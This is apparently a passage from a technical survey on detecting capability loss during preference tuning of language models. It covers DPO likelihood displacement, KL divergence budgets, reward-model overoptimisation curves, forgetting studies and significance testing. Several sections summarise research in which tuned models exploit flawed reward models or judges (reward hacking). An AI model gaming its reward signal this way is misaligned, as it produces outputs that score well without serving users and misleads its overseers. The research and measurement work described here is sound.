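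Splitting perplexity by domain is useful because one tuning run can affect domains very differently, as the weak correlations between skills in CapTrack suggest. Ivanov found that base models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, but those models differed in general quality, which affects every domain at once. Even in Ivanov's data, the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker than those between the broader mixes.

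A script can mark token types such as names, numbers and dates, or a person can mark the words that answer a question about the passage. The developer should do this before the run and without looking at the baseline's predictions. If the developer watches only the tokens that the baseline predicted confidently, some of those predictions will have been lucky, and almost any change to the model will make them look worse.

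### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely even as the reward margin grows, makes log-probabilities especially hard to read in DPO. The lost probability has to go to some other answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where it goes. They used statements that a model had to agree or disagree with in one token. After a round of supervised tuning, they ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating the experiment with ten prompts. These are some of the largest drops during training, averaged over the ten runs:

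| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

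Training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" can teach it to say "Yes". In a simplified example, each token has a position on a scale of agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2. A token's logit is its position times the model's internal state, plus a constant. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to increase the state, which lowers the logit of "Never" faster than that of "No" but also raises the logit of "Yes".

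If the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 3, 1 and 0, increasing the state by 1 changes them to 2, −1 and 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows from 2 to 3, so the DPO loss improves. But the probability of "No" drops from 84% to 49%, and the probability of "Yes" rises from 4% to 49%.

In a real model, each token has a vector of many numbers instead of one position, and Razin and colleagues show that displacement depends on how similar the two answers' vectors are. For longer answers they compare the model's internal states, $\mathbf{h}$, while it reads each answer. With $\mathbf{s}^+$ for the sum of those states over the preferred answer and $\mathbf{s}^-$ for the sum over the rejected one, their score is

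$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle \mathbf{s}^+, \mathbf{s}^-\rangle - \lVert \mathbf{s}^+\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model's representations of the two answers are more similar and that the preferred answer is more likely to lose probability. In one experiment, preference tuning intended to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

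*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows mathematically that each DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. For example, an answer that wins 70% of the time loses probability once the model implies a 90% chance of winning. A decline in an answer's probability can therefore be a correction that has no bearing on whether the model could still produce a good answer.

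*DPO-Shift* found that the chosen answers became much less likely after DPO, even in held-out preference pairs.

### Loss and task scores in the same run

Tracking held-out loss alongside scores on a range of tasks during a preference-tuning run would be the most direct test of whether the loss reveals regressions. Few studies have done this. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) came close in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, but they tracked the probability of preferred answers rather than the loss on ordinary text.

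The researchers tuned two instruction-following models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods with six settings each. One of their two datasets, UltraFeedback, had 62,600 training pairs and 647 held-out pairs. During training, they recorded the average log-probability per token of the held-out answers. They also had the models respond to 433 varied prompts and used a reward model to estimate the chance that each response would beat one from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They tested factual knowledge with about 11,600 questions from two question-answering benchmarks.

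Shi and colleagues found that a higher probability for the preferred answers did not reliably mean better responses. A curve with a single bend fitted the relation about 25% better than a straight line, and they conclude that a slightly lower probability can help the model handle new prompts. For DPO and one of the other methods, very large gaps in probability between preferred and rejected answers went with worse responses after about 1,000 steps. Factual recall, however, tended to be better when the preferred answers were more likely. A fall in log-probability may therefore be a better warning of worse factual recall than of worse responses in general, though the evidence comes from one family of models and the quality scores depend on a reward model.

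*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) offers related evidence from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The base model's original solutions became less likely during training, whether they were right or wrong. Accuracy improved on problems where the base model gave a correct solution a high probability and fell on problems it had rarely solved. It is therefore normal for a saved correct solution to become less likely during such a run, even on problems where the model is improving.

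Developers who track the probability of known answers should also record which answers gain probability when those lose it. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the log-probability of "Yes" fell by 3.5 nats in Llama while other spellings of the same word gained, and that of "No" fell by 4.4 nats in OLMo while "Yes" gained. The first change is harmless and the second reverses the meaning, but they look almost the same on a graph of the original answer's log-probability. When answers are short, developers can tell these cases apart by adding up the probabilities of all acceptable spellings. For longer answers, they have to generate responses from the model and check them.

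Shi and colleagues suggest two further warning signs, based on the ten most probable next tokens at each point in a preferred answer. The first is a fall in the tokens' total probability, which means the model's output is becoming more random. The second is a fall in their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among the ten. Entropy normally rises at first as the preferred token loses its lead, so a later fall suggests that a different token has taken over. Both signs predicted worse responses in the paper's runs, and an evaluator can compute them in the same pass through the text as the loss.

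## Using KL divergence as a warning and as a budget

Developers can measure KL divergence from the reference model without test questions that have right answers, and reinforcement learning software often computes it throughout the run. A developer can treat a sharp rise as a warning, or set a KL budget, a limit that the run should not exceed. Both uses assume that a model that has moved further from the reference model has probably lost more capability, and the evidence for that is mixed.

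### Two directions and two units

The divergence for a prompt $x$ depends on which model comes first:

$$\text{reverse KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$$\text{forward KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Reverse KL, which the RLHF objective uses, averages over answers sampled from the tuned model. Forward KL averages over answers sampled from the reference model, so it is much more sensitive to behaviour that the tuned model has lost.

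Suppose the reference model answers a prompt in French 10% of the time, and tuning cuts that to 0.01%. Counting only the choice of language, reverse KL is 0.10 nats and forward KL is 0.60. If the model stopped using French altogether, reverse KL would be only about 0.11, while forward KL would be infinite.

The unit matters too. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token:

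$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

Some charts show this sum, and others show the average per token. At 0.02 nats per token, a 50-token answer has a KL of 1 nat and a 500-token answer has a KL of 10 nats. If tuning makes answers longer, KL per answer can therefore rise while KL per token stays the same.

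### Estimating KL from samples

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so evaluators estimate the divergence from a sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common method. For each token in an answer from the tuned model, the software subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the tuned model's.

This estimate is right on average but noisy. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point in an answer, and tuning has moved their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 90% and 10%. The true reverse KL is 0.037 nats, but a single sample gives either 0.118 or −0.693. A small batch can therefore produce a negative estimate, even though KL divergence is never negative.

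*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position of the sampled answer. In the example, this gives 0.037 every time. The estimate still depends on which answers the model happens to write, but it is unbiased and has lower variance.

KL figures are hard to interpret, or to compare across runs, without knowing how they were measured. One team may report forward KL per token on maths problems, while another reports reverse KL per answer on chat prompts. Sampling temperature also affects the result, as does the token limit, because cutting off an answer leaves out the divergence of the missing tokens.

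### The penalty and the reading

The KL penalty in the training objective changes what the model learns, while measuring KL divergence only shows the result. A developer can also measure it in a run that has no penalty. This is increasingly relevant because, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, some recent large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning works without one.

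The penalty coefficient $\beta$ is also a poor substitute for a budget. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a constant, which raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

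With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the best model has a KL of 2 nats. If the developer switches to a reward model whose scores are spread twice as widely, the same $\beta$ leads to 8 nats.

One remedy is to adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this practice as common, but it still requires choosing the target. In the normal example, the reward gain equals $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so a larger budget always allows more reward, with diminishing returns. We set a limit because the reward model is imperfect.

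### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as the model moves further from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" standard of quality. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

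"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-$n$ doesn't change the model's weights, and the paper gives its KL divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL, the gold score followed these curves:

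$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ by method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and tested it up to 60,000, where it still held. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its derivative is zero:

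$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$$

The KL at the peak is $(d^*)^2$, and the score there is $b\,d^*$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at $d^* = 4.5$, or 20 nats. Raising $b$ to 0.5 moves the peak to 7.4 nats. A budget based on this formula is therefore very sensitive to the fitted constants.

Those constants depend on the reward model. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which puts the peak at a higher KL. The size of the language model mattered much less, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL. Replacing the reward model partway through a run should also raise the peak KL. Gao and colleagues calculate that refitting it so that $k$ versions each cover an equal share of the distance adds $b\log k$ inside the brackets, which multiplies the peak KL by $k^2$. This assumes that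 each new version is as good as the last and that the distances add up.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same improvement, so a KL budget for one method can't be used to set one for the other.

The more serious problem for monitoring is that Gao and colleagues measured "quality" by the score from another reward model. They did not test whether the tuned models had become worse at translation or arithmetic. The peak marks where further optimisation stops raising the gold model's score, and a skill that neither reward model's score reflects could start to decline well before then.

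### Budgets based on the amount of data

A reward model fitted on more comparisons should be safe to optimise for longer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much longer. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL budget $K$ and $M$ comparisons, the true reward can rise by at most

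$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this limit but can still lead the model to exploit errors in the reward model. They therefore recommend that the budget grow with $\log(pM)$. This is slow growth, since 500 times as many comparisons would justify only about 6.2 more nats.

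The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fitted on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95 to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula.

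Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and a method that reweights sampled answers, and they leave training a language model to future work. Their result can help us decide how a KL budget should change with the amount of data, but we can't use it to set the budget's size because reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-$n$.

### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but answers can still get worse as the model moves away from the reference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

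Win rates rose with KL and then fell. Runs that allowed a large KL often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse, so a first evaluation at the end of the first epoch would have missed their peak. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the training method least prone to this decline. Training loss predicted win rate poorly.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with about half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the finding that quality rises and then falls more strongly than they support any particular formula. As in the earlier work, the curve measures only one kind of quality, here GPT-4's preference between summaries, not the loss of other skills.

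Rafailov and colleagues also connect KL with the falling probability of chosen answers. If supervised tuning has taught the reference model to write answers like the chosen ones, the chosen answers can stand in for the model's own samples, and the average fall in their log-probability approximates forward KL. Win rates also rose and then fell as this measure increased, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that a slightly lower probability can go with better answers.

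### When a KL penalty does not prevent exploitation

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty only made the model stop earlier on the same curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found much the same with newer models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to score highly with a 14-billion-parameter judge model and measured quality with a larger one. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to exploit the smaller judge. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all led to similar exploitation.

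*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is more favourable to the penalty. Once each method's strength was tuned, training with a KL penalty worked fairly well, while training without regularisation usually improved only modestly on the SFT model. Penalising large gradients worked better than the KL penalty in most cases, especially when the reward model was weak. A KL penalty can therefore help, but it offers the least protection when the reward model is poor and a developer needs protection most.

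Kwa and colleagues show that a low KL may not limit exploitation at all if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. If one in a million of the reference model's answers mistakenly receives a reward of 1,000, a tuned model that writes such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL of only 0.08 nats. If one answer in a trillion receives a reward of a million, the tuned model can get the same gain by writing such answers once in 100,000 times, with a KL of about 0.00015 nats. When rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough, the average reward can rise without limit while the KL approaches zero and the answers get no better.

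The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have such heavy tails. They searched for text with unusually high rewards and found that using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average reward by just 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the KL penalty improves the answers. But errors are often related to quality or style, so this guarantee may not apply in practice.

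### *RL's Razor*

None of these studies measured lost skills, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did in *RL's Razor*, and they claim that KL predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting with six benchmarks unrelated to those tasks, including MMLU, IFEval and the coding test HumanEval. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

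For each task, the study compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. It used dozens of models trained with different settings to find the best combinations of new and old performance. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while leaving the old scores almost unchanged. Supervised tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more of the old skills, especially after training on maths.

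To find out why, they built a small experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network to recognise clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then trained it further on digits alone. The network could answer "even" by choosing any even digit, so many different patterns of answers were equally correct. The researchers checked which measurements of change on the digit task best predicted the loss on clothing:

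| Measurement | Variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

(Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of answers.)

Supervised and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve, so forgetting depended on how far the network had moved, regardless of the method. Supervised tuning on the correct labels calculated to have the lowest KL made the network forget even less than reinforcement learning did.

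A further comparison on the chemistry task showed that reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model because it trains on the model's own answers. Training on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. SimPO, a preference method that used good and bad answers written by other models, caused about as much forgetting as supervised tuning.

This suggests that direct preference methods may not be safe, but in CapTrack, DPO caused much less damage than supervised tuning. The difference may be partly because SimPO, unlike DPO, has no reference model in its loss.

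For the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71, which is strong but well below 0.96. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Some of the fit may also come from the contrast between supervised runs, which had high KL and heavy forgetting, and reinforcement learning runs, which had neither. A developer watching one run needs to know whether KL tracks forgetting within that run, which is a harder test.

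They acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills. They also don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models or a wider range of tasks, and they did not study reinforcement learning that reuses older samples. The rewards came from checkable answers, so the study is not direct evidence about tuning toward people's preferences.

### Evidence against a general rule

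Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the claim in a different setting. They trained chat models on two sets of documents, one of invented news stories that contradicted what the models knew and one of biomedical texts. For two of the models, they compared the KL per token on the training documents with the losses on IFEval and on a set of hard maths problems. A positive correlation means that models with a larger KL forgot more:

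| Model and documents | IFEval | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six points, so its magnitude would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The negative values are still evidence against a strong general rule. An $R^2$ of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, which is outside the rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.55 (−0.94 to 0.47).

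Padmanabhan and colleagues found less forgetting overall with the biomedical documents, which could make any relationship harder to see. This is only a partial explanation, because Qwen's losses in maths still ranged from 3 to 17 points across five versions of supervised tuning. The newer study also didn't use reinforcement learning, so it lacks the contrast between methods that may have strengthened the relationship in *RL's Razor*.

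Adding a KL penalty to supervised tuning gave inconsistent results too. When tuned on the news stories, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 37 to 24 on the maths test without the penalty but only to 36 with it. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 50 to 24 without it and to 28 with it. Llama tuned on the biomedical texts scored lower on IFEval with the penalty (81) than without it (85).

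Context distillation, the method Padmanabhan and colleagues propose, relies on KL. It trains a model to predict a sentence without its context as the original model would with the context. In one comparison at the highest learning rate tested, a model trained this way lost about 8 points on IFEval, while one trained with supervised tuning lost 15. Training a model to match its earlier predictions can therefore protect skills even if measured KL poorly predicts which models have lost them.

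### What the theory explains

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a simplified model that can produce an old behaviour, with probability $w$, or a new one. In the simplest case, the two behaviours have no outputs in common. Supervised tuning on the new behaviour alone minimises the forward KL from the new data to the model,

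$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_w] = \log\frac{1}{1-w} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}}]$$

where $q_w$ is the whole model and $q_{\text{new}}$ is its version of the new behaviour. The first term is 0.69 when $w = 0.5$, 0.11 when $w = 0.1$, and zero when $w = 0$. Training therefore keeps reducing the old behaviour's probability, even if the model can perform both behaviours perfectly.

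They contrast this with minimising reverse KL toward a target that gives the old behaviour a share $\alpha$. The part of that objective that depends on how often the model uses each behaviour is

$$w\log\frac{w}{\alpha} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

which is smallest when $w = \alpha$, so the old behaviour survives.

Reverse KL preserves the old behaviour because its target includes that behaviour by construction. The formulas show that forward KL also preserves it when the target includes it, so reverse KL is not inherently safer. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan likewise find that mixing a share of old examples into supervised training preserves the same share of the old behaviour. This fits with InstructGPT, where adding pretraining text recovered skills that a stronger KL penalty did not.

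The theory is also consistent with the finding that forward KL predicts forgetting. *RL's Razor* uses forward KL as a measurement to compare the original model with the tuned one, while the theory treats it as a training objective that compares new data with the model being trained. Neither result establishes which direction of KL to plot, but forward KL has the practical advantage of rising more sharply when the model stops doing something it used to do.

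### A low reading with a serious loss

An average over prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose the KL is 0.01 nats per token on 99% of prompts and 2 nats on the other 1%. If all the answers are equally long, the average is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 2 = 0.0299$$

Suppose KL divergence is 0.01 nats per token on 99% of prompts and 2 nats per token on the remaining 1%. A chart of the average would show about 0.03, the same as if every prompt had shifted slightly, even though the model's answers to that 1% could be completely different. If the software uses 100 random prompts per reading, there is a 37% chance that none of the affected prompts appears, and the chart would then show 0.01.

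To guard against this, the developer can measure KL on a fixed set of prompts and record it separately for each domain, along with the prompts that have the highest values. The set should include prompts from the capability suite, because the KL that training software reports usually covers only the tuning prompts.

Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny, well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget, so a small KL can matter even when it is measured on the right prompts. For example, one wrong digit can spoil a long calculation.

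### A high reading with no loss

Suppose tuning raises the probability that an answer begins with "Sure" from 1% to 95%, and the rest of the answer stays the same. Counting only whether the answer starts with that word, the reverse KL is

$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.01} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.99} \approx 4.2 \text{ nats}$$

A harmless change that adds 4.2 nats of KL divergence per answer could use up more than half of a 7-nat budget without making any answer less accurate. Averaged over a 20-token answer, it is 0.21 nats per token, but over 400 tokens it is about 0.01, so the same change can look alarming or trivial depending on the answer's length.

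Plotting KL by position in the answer would reveal this case, because nearly all the divergence would be at the first token. The developer could also give both models the same opening and measure the KL of what follows. A change of tone throughout the answer is harder to distinguish from a change of content, and in that case testing the model's skills is more useful than measuring KL.

### What a budget can guarantee

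There is one firm guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, if the average KL per answer on a set of prompts is $D$, the probability of a correct answer on those prompts can change by at most

$$\sqrt{D/2}$$

A KL of 0.02 nats per answer therefore limits any fall in accuracy to 10 percentage points. A KL of 0.5 nats limits it to 50 points, and at 2 nats or more the inequality sets no limit. A KL of 0.03 nats per token adds up to 9 nats over a 300-token answer, so budgets of the usual size guarantee almost nothing about accuracy. The inequality also applies only to the prompts and sampling settings that the developer measured.

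A KL budget has to be based on experience with similar runs. The developer can do a pilot run, test the capability suite at several levels of KL, and note where each skill starts to decline. These results are a better guide than the peak of an overoptimisation curve, because they measure the skills the developer wants to protect. The developer should repeat the pilot if the reward model, tuning method or prompts change substantially. A jump in KL during a run is a good reason to run the capability suite early, but the regular tests are still needed when KL stays flat.

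## Deciding whether a drop is real

Suppose a model scored 51% on a 1,000-question test before tuning and 49% afterwards. Tuning may have made it worse, or the difference may be luck. A significance test calculates how likely a drop at least this large would be if the model's true accuracy had not changed. This probability is called the p-value, and by convention researchers call a drop significant when the p-value is below 5%.

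### Comparing the models question by question

Both checkpoints answered the same questions, so the developer can line up their results:

| | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right before tuning | 450 | 60 |
| Wrong before tuning | 40 | 450 |

The 900 questions with unchanged results don't affect the drop. It comes entirely from the 100 flips, the questions that one checkpoint got right and the other got wrong. If the two checkpoints were equally accurate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses only 2.8% of the time, so the drop is significant.

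Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat the scores as independent, as if each model had sat a different exam. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error) would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.51\times 0.49}{1000}+\frac{0.49\times 0.51}{1000}}\approx 2.2\text{ points}$$

If the two models' scores are treated as independent, a two-point drop has a p-value of about 0.19, so it could be dismissed as chance. Much of the standard error in that comparison comes from the possibility that one model got harder questions, which can't happen when both answer the same ones. Comparing their results question by question lowers the standard error to about 1 point. Developers should therefore save the result for every question at every checkpoint, because this comparison can't be made from total scores alone.

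Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend this comparison, known as the exact one-sided McNemar test. If $b$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ went the other way, the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

The test is one-sided because it looks only for drops. A two-sided test, which also looks for gains, would double the p-value in the example to 0.057 and miss the drop.

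Kübler and colleagues applied the test to 13 compressed versions of four models, most of them stored at lower numerical precision. The smallest drop they detected was 0.3 points, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Out of 20,282 questions, the compressed version got 453 wrong that the original got right, and 395 right that the original got wrong, which gives a p-value of 0.025. The evidence for this drop is weaker than it looks, because they ran three kinds of test on each of the 13 versions, and one p-value of 0.025 could easily turn up by chance among so many. A 0.6-point drop in another version of the same model is much more certain, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

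They studied compression rather than preference tuning. The same arithmetic applies to a tuned model, but tuning may well flip more answers, which would make a drop of a given size harder to detect.

A tiny p-value also can't rule out a faulty measurement. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored one model's solutions to GSM8K, the school maths test, changing only the rule for extracting final answers. The score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, a difference that would be overwhelmingly significant under a McNemar test.

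### How many questions a test needs

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real drop of a given size. Kübler and colleagues give a formula for it, which can be rearranged to find the number of questions needed:

$$N = \frac{p_{\text{flip}}\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true drop and $p_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of questions that flip. The other two terms come from the normal distribution, with $z_\alpha = 1.645$ for a 5% one-sided test and $z_\beta = 0.84$ for 80% power. If 10% of questions flip, detecting a one-point drop takes

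$$\frac{0.10\times(1.645+0.84)^2}{0.01^2}\approx 6{,}200\text{ questions}$$

With 1,000 questions, the same test would detect a one-point drop only about 26% of the time. Detecting a drop half as large requires four times as many questions, and doubling the flip rate doubles the number required. A developer can estimate the flip rate from a pilot run.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving compute by removing questions unlikely to flip. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro ten times with some randomness, and 5,604 questions gave the same result every time. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another. Removing such questions is riskier for preference tuning, which could break a skill that the baseline had always used correctly. A developer who trims the test should keep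 a sample of the questions the baseline always gets right.

### Noise when nothing has changed

Even with the sampling temperature at zero, a model may give different results when a test is repeated. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its answers to 25,282 questions flipped between right and wrong. Nearly all the flips were on a set of hard maths problems, where the rate was 6.6%. Rounding errors can change one token, after which a long solution may go in a different direction. Moving the model to different hardware raised the overall flip rate to 2.7%. None of these reruns showed a significant drop, because the losses and gains were nearly equal.

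The flip rate is therefore a poor indicator of capability loss. Two compressed versions of the model had almost the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first was as accurate as the original and the second was 0.8 points less accurate.

Sampling at a higher temperature adds more variation. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes running each model three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The least stable benchmarks tended to be small, including one with 100 questions and one with 180. Several of the larger ones had a standard deviation of 0.2 points or less.

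*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning a test measures only prediction noise, because the questions stay the same. A graph of scores during training has the same limitation, so a smooth decline on 100 questions may reflect only how those questions happened to suit the two models. The McNemar test accounts for both kinds of noise when each model answers each question once.

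Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. Wang gives an example with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. These are the differences needed for significance in a two-sided test:

| Comparison | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate totals | 11 points |
| Question by question | 8 points |
| Question by question, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

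Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-engineering tasks. The runs differed by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and by 3.5 when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging needs no extra test runs, but it would blur a sudden drop between two of those checkpoints.

Repeated answers to the same question don't count as extra questions. If a developer ran a benchmark ten times, got identical results and entered them all into the McNemar test, the p-value would shrink although the evidence had not improved. Kübler and colleagues instead average the answers to each question and use a permutation test. For each question, the test randomly decides whether to swap the two models' scores. It then recalculates the drop, and repeats the process many times. The p-value is roughly the share of repetitions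 with a drop at least as large as the observed one. This method also works for graded scores, such as those for translation.

The training run also adds noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating the same training recipe with a different seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. The resulting variation was about twice the sampling error that evaluators usually report. This variation matters a great deal when deciding whether the recipe is to blame for a drop, because another run with the same settings might not have the problem. It doesn't matter when deciding only whether one particular checkpoint is worse than its baseline.

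Repeating a large run to measure noise is often too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. In preference tuning, this can overstate the noise if the model is still changing.

### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "preserved"

Suppose that on a 200-question test, a model now misses 12 questions it used to get right and gets right 8 it used to miss. Its score has fallen by two points, with a p-value of 0.25, so the drop is not significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 5.7, so the model may well have lost five points on a test too small to show it. Counting the absence of a significant drop as success would make smaller tests easier to pass.

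To claim that a skill has survived, the developer has to rule out a loss large enough to matter. This requires a margin $m$, the largest change the developer is willing to ignore. The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the data rule out both a drop of $m$ or more and a gain of $m$ or more. At the 5% level, they do if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$. A developer watching for regressions needs only the test for a drop.

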